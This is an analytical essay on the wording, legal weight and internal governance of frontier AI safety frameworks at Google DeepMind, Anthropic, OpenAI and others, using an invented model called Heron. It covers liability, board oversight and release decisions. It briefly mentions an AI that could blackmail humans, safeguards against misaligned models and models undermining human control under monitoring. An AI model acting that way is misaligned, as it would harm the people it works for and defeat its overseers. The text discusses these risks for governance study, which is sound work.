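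The case has two consequences for frameworks. First, as more developers publish similar safeguards, a company without them will find it harder to claim it was careful. Every policy that METR compared already includes deployment safeguards, so a developer that released a powerful model with none would look like an outlier. Second, if every developer skips an affordable precaution, a court may still conclude that all of them should have taken it, so copying the wording of rivals' frameworks gives a developer only partial protection.

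The firm sentence would help the hospital because it shows that the company knew about outside testing and thought it worth doing. It would not settle the case, since courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence, not as the legal standard, because a company might well promise more than ordinary care requires. The hedged sentence is less useful to the hospital, but it still shows that the company foresaw serious cyber risks. Either sentence would make it harder for the company to claim that nobody could have expected the attack.

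A narrower argument is that the promise itself created the duty. Under a long-standing rule, someone who takes on a task to protect others may owe them reasonable care in doing it, particularly if they relied on it or if doing it carelessly made things worse. The firm sentence fits this rule better than the hedged one. It is uncertain whether a bare promise is enough, and a hospital that had never heard of the framework could hardly claim to have relied on it.

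Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The company would blame the criminals and argue that an outside test would have missed the weakness they used. Courts also have not settled how rules about human decisions apply to software that acts with little supervision, a problem Anthropic raises in its filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks, according to The News International, but his view does not bind courts.

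A successful claim could be enormous. In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. That risk gives a developer a financial reason to keep records of its precautions, whether or not it publishes a promise about them.

### What the board must watch

Directors owe their company a duty to oversee its business. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. These claims are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

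*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more concrete. Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. A shareholder obtained board records and found no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report problems to the directors. Managers had received warnings for years. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government food rules, but the court said this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety.

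An AI company whose main product might help attackers shut down hospitals has a comparable central risk. Delaware courts, however, have been much more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company broke the law than when it took a bad business risk. In 2023 and 2024, no statute required safety testing of frontier models, so directors could have argued that the risk was a matter of business judgement. SB 53 weakens that argument by making compliance with a published framework a legal duty.

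In this area, the wording of the public promise matters less than what happens after publication. If the company had published the firm sentence about Heron, shareholders would ask how the board learned whether outside tests took place, and the promise would make it look worse if the minutes recorded no report on the subject. The hedged sentence gives shareholders less to quote, but a board that received no safety reports at all would be exposed to a claim under *Marchand* with either version.

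Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware's statute for such companies requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. That gives directors some room to delay a profitable release. But the statute doesn't let those affected people sue to enforce the balance, which leaves enforcement to shareholders. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its S-1 that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. If so, suing directors over their oversight is one of the few options shareholders have.

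### The price of hedging

The company that published the hedged sentence is better off in most of these cases. The FTC has a harder claim to prove, investors probably lose early, and the hospital has weaker evidence. A lawyer whose only task was to reduce liability for the text would therefore almost always choose "aim to" over "will".

This protection is limited, because a statement of intention is also a statement of fact about what the speaker intends. If emails showed that Heron's executives had already decided never to pay for outside tests when they published "we aim to", the statement would have been false. The phrase protects a company only if the aim is real, and the company should be able to prove that it is with, for example, a budget or a contract.

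Silence gives a company only partial protection. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer could therefore say nothing about outside testing, but it could not announce that experts had tested Heron and leave out that they broke its safeguards within an hour. Once it registers shares for sale to the public, it must disclose its material risks. SB 53 has since added its own ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

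A developer gains no comparable advantage in a negligence case by staying silent. A court can find that it should have tested its safeguards whether or not it promised to. Having no written procedure also weakens its defence, because a specific procedure and records that staff followed it are good evidence of care even when the safeguards fail. The same records would also help the developer's directors.

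Loosening a safety promise can also damage a company's reputation, depending on what readers thought the company had promised, which may be simpler than the text. After Anthropic loosened its policy in 2026, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute recalled the original, in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, as a pledge to stop building models if their abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. The emergency clause in version 1.0 might have helped Anthropic in court, but it did little for the company's reputation with a critic who remembered the promise to pause.

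Under these rules, a careful lawyer would probably make firm promises about procedure and cautious ones about results, though this is an inference from the law and not a description of any company's drafting. A company controls whether it holds a meeting, sends a report to the board or hires an outside tester, so it can promise those things firmly at modest risk and gain useful evidence by keeping its word. It has much less control over whether a safeguard will withstand next year's attackers. Even firm promises about procedure are safe only if someone inside the company has the authority and the records to make staff keep them.

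## Who decides inside the company, and what the general counsel does

Tom Lue was both general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind when it published version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, and he helped present it to the press. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), he talked mostly about technology. He said the company's tests and safeguards had to change because models had begun to improve when given extra computing power during use, and because agents were arriving.

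Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) credits five people with developing the update and nine with leading the work, among them Lue, chief executive Demis Hassabis and Helen King, who ran the responsibility team. It also thanks a longer list of people, including Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and a former general counsel of the company. The credits show that senior lawyers took part, but not which clauses they wrote or changed.

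Lue later took a broader role as vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind, where he oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue*. The same executive therefore oversees the staff who advise on what the law requires, those who present the company's views on AI law to governments, and those who govern frontier safety. Neither of his titles shows that he approves releases. He had earlier been deputy general counsel at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and a lawyer in the White House budget office and the Justice Department.

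### From three named councils to an unnamed function

Google did not specify who would make decisions in version 1.0 of its framework. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that when a model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan. It gave as examples the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

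Google introduced the names of the three councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so it could have sent a plan to one council, all three or a fourth body and still have complied. It named nobody, even as an example, to make the larger decision of whether a safety case was good enough for general release.

The company's other descriptions of the two DeepMind councils suggest that their role is more to advise than to approve or block. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* says that the Responsibility and Safety Council, which King chairs with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams that run them. In an April post on AGI, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks and makes recommendations.

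Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, dropped all three names and the requirement that anyone approve a response plan.

| Version | Who approves the response plan | Who approves a release | What the approver must find | Who checks the framework itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
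| 2.0, February 2025 | Governance bodies "such as" the three councils | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | The safety case is adequate | AGI Safety Council reviews how staff apply it |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | The safety case is adequate | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | The residual risk is acceptable | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

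Version 2.0 required a governance body to approve response plans. Losing that approval matters because the plan comes early and can include anything from new safeguards to a higher alert threshold. Under the published text of the later versions, staff could choose the plan themselves, and the governance function is guaranteed a say only before deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds a one-paragraph section on governance. Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but doesn't say what they are or who holds them. The new glossary defines terms such as "response plans" and "low-risk external deployments", but not "governance function".

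The unnamed function can also let Google skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, when it decides that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold. That may be sensible for a release to ten vetted researchers, but it means that the same body applies the rule and grants the exceptions.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Of the publicly described bodies, this forum best fits the "appropriate governance function", but the match is an inference. The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which gives the board and management recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities but has no stated power over releases.

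Google could name the forum and reserve the right to replace it, with a public notice each time. There are fair reasons for leaving the names out. Companies often rename committees, so a framework that names one can be out of date within months. SB 53 makes this more serious because it requires a developer to follow its published framework, which the developer could break by reorganising. The need for flexibility explains why a company would avoid a permanent promise about a committee, but it is a weaker reason for not telling readers which committee has the job today.

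### What a lawyer can change

A legal and governance team can shape a framework without setting any capability thresholds, for example by writing the definitions that determine which models come up for governance review. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind required approval for "large scale" internal deployments of a model that had reached a threshold for AI research. In version 3.1, it required approval for "high-risk" deployments, which it defined by what staff use the model for. If twenty engineers used such a model to build the company's security systems, they would need approval under version 3.1 but might not under version 3.0. If ten thousand employees used it to draft emails, the reverse would probably be true.

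Two smaller edits in version 3.1 also matter. Google removed "reliably" from the statement in version 3.0 that its process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, which makes the claim more modest. It also removed "for example" from the introduction to its conditions for accepting a risk, which makes the commitment firmer because the conditions are no longer only illustrations. These edits are documented, but it is an inference that lawyers asked for them, since a scientist who doubted the word "reliably" could also have removed it.

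A second area is decision rights, where someone has to turn a general assurance of senior review into a rule about who signs off, on what evidence and at what stage. Lue's former title, head of governance, suggests that this was part of his job, but that is also an inference because Google hasn't published his duties.

An escalation rule tells staff which findings they must report, to whom and how quickly, so that problems reach the person with the authority to decide. Google DeepMind states that its internal reviews have escalation procedures, but does not describe the route they follow. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) is more specific. If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

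Lawyers also affect what records exist and who can see them. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A company could withhold a lawyer's memo on whether a failed test triggers a legal duty, but it couldn't make the test result privileged by copying a lawyer on it.

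Legal privilege is harder to apply when the general counsel also runs governance, because it covers legal advice but not business decisions. If that person writes "I don't think this risk is acceptable", a court would have to decide whether they were advising as a lawyer or making a judgement as an executive. Privilege can also be misused. In an antitrust case over online advertising, federal judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in 2025 that Google's misuse of privilege might well deserve sanctions, although she didn't impose any. That case didn't concern AI safety, and there is no public evidence that Google DeepMind has used privilege to hide test results.

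Checking that documents are consistent is another natural task for lawyers. When Google releases a model, it may describe the same test in a model card, a longer safety report and a blog post, while Alphabet describes the same risks to investors. If one text described a safeguard as effective and another described it as unproven, a regulator or plaintiff could use the contradiction. Someone at Google very likely compares these texts before publication, but there is no public information about who does it or whether that person can change a scientist's conclusion.

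The last power is control of amendments. Google promised in version 3.0 that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and in version 3.1 that it "will be reviewed" that often. The new wording is more accurate if a review might find nothing to change, but it lets Google keep its promise without publishing anything new. In both versions, governance bodies review the revised framework, but Google does not state that any of them must approve it.

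### How the other developers divide the decision

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. Staff give them one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. If they decide to release it, they first send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

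The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, handles reports that staff have broken it, and tells the board about serious breaches. Much of this resembles a compliance lawyer's work, but Anthropic gave the post to scientists. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, took it over in October 2024. Outsiders therefore have a named person to hold responsible, though he co-founded the company whose releases he approves.

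OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a panel of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group advises whether safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for a chief executive to reject the group's advice unnoticed.

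OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when the company restructured and Delaware's attorney general set conditions for not objecting. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to these conditions with the attorney general, so it can't remove them by revising its framework.

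The remaining developers published less. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, who receive the test results and a recommendation. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) leaves the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Amazon, senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide on release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies on "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk, and does not identify a committee that approves releases.

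The table compares Google's version 3.1 with these 2025 texts. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not named | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Governments, as an aim, if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material public risk |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No procedure stated | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before release |
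| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Safety and Security Committee; employees on request |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | No procedure stated | The board, through general oversight |
| Meta | Product, research and other reviewers | "A leadership team" | Not stated | Not stated |
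| Amazon | Testing team | Senior leaders | Not stated | Head of the model team, chief security officer and legal counsel |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified | Not stated | Law enforcement, if a threat is imminent |

"Not stated" means that the company hasn't published a procedure for stopping a release. The board may still be able to stop one, because it can normally dismiss the chief executive. But without such a procedure, a director has to notice the problem unprompted and then persuade colleagues to act, perhaps days before a launch.

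### OpenAI's lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo

Someone has to decide whether a matter should go to a committee before the committee can rule on it. The best-known dispute over that decision took place at OpenAI in 2023 and concerned what the company's lawyers had said. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described it in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of chief executive Sam Altman.

At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint safety board that reviewed models before release. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through that board. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who told her he had not said so. Shortly before independent directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, gave them documents that included a record of the exchange. The directors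 reinstated Altman within days.

Hagey also reports that earlier, in late 2022, Altman told directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him for the documents and that most of the screenshots in them came from Murati. He also acknowledged that he had not checked some of what she told him. His testimony supports Hagey's account of where the documents came from, but it is not a second eyewitness account of what Altman or the lawyers said.

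The lawyer's denial also leaves some doubt, because Altman referred to the legal department, and someone else there could have given him an informal opinion, or he could have misunderstood one. The law firm WilmerHale later examined the dismissal for OpenAI, which reported in March 2024 that the firm had found the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. That finding does not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the review.

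The dispute came before OpenAI's first framework, published a month after the dismissal, but a framework would not necessarily have prevented it. A lawyer's opinion that a review "isn't required" can in effect be a release decision, because the people who would have done the review no longer get to decide. Murati had to ask the lawyer herself. A simple safeguard is to require any such opinion in writing, with the lawyer's name and reasons, and to send a copy to the body that would have done the review.

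### Whether lawyers should lead safety governance

Lawyers have advantages in this job because they are used to writing rules that others must follow, documenting compliance, and telling executives that a popular plan has to wait. They also usually sit outside the team that built the model, whose members may have spent a year working towards its launch.

Company lawyers have professional duties that most product managers lack. Under the ethics rules in most US states, a company's lawyer who learns that a colleague is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally report it to more senior people, and to the board if necessary. Lawyers who represent listed companies such as Alphabet before the Securities and Exchange Commission have a similar federal duty. These rules had limited force while safety frameworks were voluntary, but under SB 53, a lawyer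 who discovers a serious breach of a published framework may have to report it upward.

However, the duty exists to protect the company, which is the lawyer's client, and not outsiders such as a hospital that might suffer a cyberattack. The company's interests usually match those of outsiders, because a disaster would be ruinous for the developer too. They diverge when a risk falls mostly on outsiders, or when writing down a danger would help future plaintiffs. A lawyer may then give the company sound advice to say less, investigate less formally or settle quietly, any of which can leave the engineers and the board knowing too little.

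General Motors is a warning about what can happen when in-house lawyers treat a safety problem mainly as a series of lawsuits. For years its cars had a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. Its lawyers saw the resulting injury claims and settled them one by one. Anton Valukas, the lawyer the company hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that they had not told the general counsel about the pattern until that year, when the company began its recalls. The lawyers had information that could have led to an earlier recall.

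In its *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the inspector general of the US health department advises health care organizations that a compliance officer should neither lead the legal department nor report to it, and should have direct access to the board. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, since the person who looks for violations should not also defend the company against claims about them. By that standard, Lue's original two titles are a questionable combination, and he later took on public policy as well.

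Google decided to transfer 90 people from DeepMind's AI Responsibility team to its Global Affairs division in early September 2026, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT based on Quartz. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users. Global Affairs handles government relations, lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports concern inside the company that the move could reduce the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models.

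Google had made the opposite argument two years earlier, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* (April 2024) that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It now says the transfer out of DeepMind will bring safety and responsibility teams together and give them more influence over models and products. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, King, who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its size, computing resources and access to DeepMind.

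Both arguments have some merit. Testers who work beside the developers learn about problems sooner, but they may also share the developers' wish to launch. Moving the team to another division reduces that pressure, but Global Affairs has its own interest in how dangerous Google's models appear to legislators.

On balance, lawyers are well suited to drafting the rules, keeping the records and making sure that findings reach the right people, but they are poorly placed to decide how much risk the public should bear. Someone else should make that decision, and the testers should be able to reach the board without going through the legal or policy department. OpenAI's published structure comes closest to this, because its safety committee can stop a release and its directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety questions. Google may have a similar separation internally, but its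 published framework does not show whether a tester in Global Affairs who objects to a launch can take that objection to the Launch Review forum or the board without a policy executive's consent.

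## 2025: how the companies worded what they would promise

Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025 and version 3.0 on 22 September. Meta published its first framework in February, OpenAI replaced its beta framework on 15 April, and Anthropic amended its policy in March and May. All four companies promised to look for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. The frameworks differ mainly in how much each company left for itself to decide later.

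Google's two versions are the easiest to compare because one company wrote both within eight months. The table shows Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) beside its successor.

| Clause | Version 2.0, February | Version 3.0, September |
|---|---|---|
| When someone must approve a safety case | Before "general availability" | Before any external deployment, and before large-scale internal use of models at an AI research threshold |
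| Safety case after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Stopping | A response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or development | No mention of a hold |
| Cyber threshold | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, or drastically cuts the cost of attacks on poorly defended organisations | Enough help with high-impact attacks for additional harm "at severe scale" |
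| AI research threshold | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example double | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Comparison with rivals' models | For security only | For security and for misuse safeguards |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | An exploratory threshold |

The change in the first row tightened the framework. Version 2.0's rule covered only general availability, so Google could apparently have offered the public a limited trial, without an approved safety case, of a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Version 3.0 closed that gap. Most of the other changes to existing clauses gave Google more leeway. Stelling and colleagues count several of them as weakened commitments, though they caution that a company can simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

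### Discretionary verbs

Google's wording on stopping work became softer with each version. In May 2024 it wrote that it "would put on hold" further work, or use additional protocols, if a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", wording that even a plan that never considered a hold would satisfy. In version 3.0, Google listed conditions under which it would treat a risk as acceptable, introducing them with "if, for example". A reader can infer that work should stop when no such condition holds, but Google no longer said it would stop.

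xAI made a similar change between its draft of February 2025 and its finished framework of August. In the draft, it committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats. In August it wrote "we may notify", according to Stelling and colleagues, who also found that xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

A firmly worded commitment can still leave the company discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards", but the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the word "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to judge how much reduction is enough.

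### Thresholds that rest on undefined words

Google's cyber threshold in version 3.0 depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline, given in a footnote, is a world without generative AI. Google doesn't define "severe", so a reader can't tell whether an attack that killed two hundred people would count.

OpenAI did define severe harm. It set the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the same revision, it removed persuasion from its tracked risks, partly on the ground that persuasion didn't fit this definition, and said it would handle the subject through other policies. Google added its manipulation threshold five months later.

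OpenAI defined severe harm but did not say how much risk of it the company would accept. Suppose that, even after its developer has added safeguards, Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 5,000 people, an average of five deaths a year. The harm is severe by OpenAI's definition, but the framework gives no way to tell whether one in a thousand is "sufficiently" low.

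Some thresholds can be expressed in numbers. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement includes a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. People could dispute what counts as a generation, but they could measure how long the improvement took. Google, by contrast, deleted "e.g. 2x" from its own research threshold.

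The layout of a text can also leave a condition unclear. In its cybersecurity table, OpenAI required protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, but mentioned long-range autonomy only in the adjacent risk description. A 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned whether the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

Anthropic relied more on defined terms, which a company can redefine. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Version 2.2, which followed on 14 May, narrowed the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard had required protection against theft of the model weights by Anthropic's own employees. The new version excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it.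 Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement at the last minute to meet it.

Defending against trusted engineers is expensive, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave it for a higher level. But the company relaxed the rule just before it first had to meet it.

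### Safeguards to be specified later

OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, and described possible safeguards only for High. For Critical models, its instruction was to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Google had also not specified safeguards for models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their reasoning. Its safeguards entry in version 3.0 reads "Future work: We are actively researching approaches".

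Both companies admitted that they didn't yet know what would work. If a model reaches the relevant capability before they know, OpenAI's default is to stop, so delay sets OpenAI back. Google stated no default and called its whole section on misalignment "illustrative only". But OpenAI's halt lasts only until it writes a standard, and OpenAI decides whether that standard is good enough.

That clause became relevant to an actual model on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

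Even for the High threshold, OpenAI said its safeguards were illustrative and should not be treated as a definitive list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from shortly after the framework's publication, calls the High standard "super vague". It describes the directions for preventing misuse as fine, but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

### Competitor clauses

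A competitor clause lets a developer weigh or relax its safeguards in light of what rival models offer. OpenAI's is the most detailed of the four. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its own requirements in that area only if it:

- assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
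- publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Suppose a rival releases a model that matches Heron's cyber abilities but blocks only 60 percent of attack requests, while Heron blocks 99 percent. The argument for adjusting is that attackers will use the rival's model, so Heron's extra strictness inconveniences honest customers and stops few attacks. If OpenAI's clause applied to Heron, its developer could in principle lower its block rate to 61 percent, as long as it announced the change and judged that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully grown. Outsiders could check the announcement and, with enough information, the comparison with the rival, but they'd have to take the judgement about overall risk largely on trust.

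The clause has no rule for raising the safeguards again if the rival fixes its model. Separately, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on rivals' models. OpenAI does not commit in that passage to acknowledging this publicly, so a rival's behaviour could influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

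The other developers attached fewer conditions, or different ones.

| Developer | What a rival's conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The level of safeguards it requires | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic | The safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate |
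| Google, version 3.0 | Whether misuse safeguards and security are adequate | None specific to the comparison |
| Meta | Whether a model reaches the threshold at all | None stated |

In 2023 Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models in its baseline because doing so could start a race to the bottom. It later reversed this position, writing in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote that if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

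Google listed the comparison with other developers' models among the factors for a safety case. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, it wrote, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The comparison affects how much Google must do after its model reaches a misuse CCL, but not whether the model has reached it, because Google measures that against a world without generative AI. Google left this factor out of its safety cases for AI research capabilities.

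Version 2.0 already let Google reconsider its recommended security by comparison with similar models. Stelling and colleagues write that it had no such provision, which is right only for deployment safeguards. Version 2.0 required that the other models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", while version 3.0 required only that they had "weaker security applied".

Meta built the comparison with rivals' models into its threshold, which a model reaches if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario. On a natural reading, Meta's model would no longer meet that threshold once a rival's model enabled the same scenario. The threshold's requirements would then stop applying, so Meta would not need to relax them or announce a change.

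Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. The main worry is that each company's minimum safeguards depend on the others'. If one developer lowers its safeguards, a second can cite that to justify lowering its own, and a third can cite both. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI can meet the condition by being only slightly more protective.

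### Safeguards that need the whole industry

Google went further and wrote that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem when it introduced version 2.0, and gave the security of model weights as an example. If five companies hold models that can automate AI research and one guards its weights badly, a thief will steal from that one. The other four will have spent heavily on security without keeping the capability from the thief.

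Google addressed its security levels to "the field of frontier AI" as recommendations. For a model that can fully automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommended level 4, which would require exceptional protection, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. It stressed that the whole field must adopt this level, but Google could also accept a lower one if it matched the security that others applied to similar models. The argument for adoption across the field is sound, but the text doesn't make clear whether Google would be obliged to reach level 4 if its competitors didn't.

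Google could have used the same argument to make a conditional promise, for example to reach level 4 within six months of two named rivals making the same promise. That would have protected Google from acting alone and given the rivals a reason to join. The published version describes the problem but does not commit Google to its part of the solution.

### One commitment at four strengths

Heron's developer wants to say something about publishing its safety tests. These invented sentences run from the strongest to the weakest.

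| Wording | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|
| "We will publish our dangerous-capability results on or before the first day that any member of the public can use a new model." | Nearly everything. Two dates settle it. |
| "We will publish our dangerous-capability results when we release a new frontier model." | Whether a report exists. The company can dispute what counts as a "release" or a "frontier model". |
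| "We aim to publish safety information around the time of major launches." | A pattern over several models. One missing report proves little. |
| "We may share relevant safety information, as appropriate." | Nothing. No conduct would break it. |

The first two sentences use the same verb, but the second is weaker because the company chose a trigger that it can interpret for itself. In 2025, Google was accused of relying on that kind of ambiguity.

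### Whether Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published no model card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the model's production launch. According to TIME, she described such releases as a limited way to gather feedback, but Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days earlier.

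The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. The document concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

On 29 August, sixty members of the UK's national and devolved legislatures accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. The signatories relied on the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its label. They asked Google to define deployment that way, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name the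 agencies and outside testers involved with each model.

Google rejected the accusation. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the government's AI Security Institute, as part of Google's development process. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after 25 March. The two statements are compatible if the model was still in development while the public was using it, which again depends on treating an experimental release as less than a full release.

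The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, which weakens the accusation that Google reported late. PauseAI's campaign briefing, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. The accusation about outside testers is stronger. Signatories had agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in their assessments. When Fortune asked in April whether the British institute had tested the model, Google didn't answer, nor did it disclose this in its later technical reports. But the Seoul text set no deadline for that explanation either, and Google eventually named the institute and three private testers to TIME.

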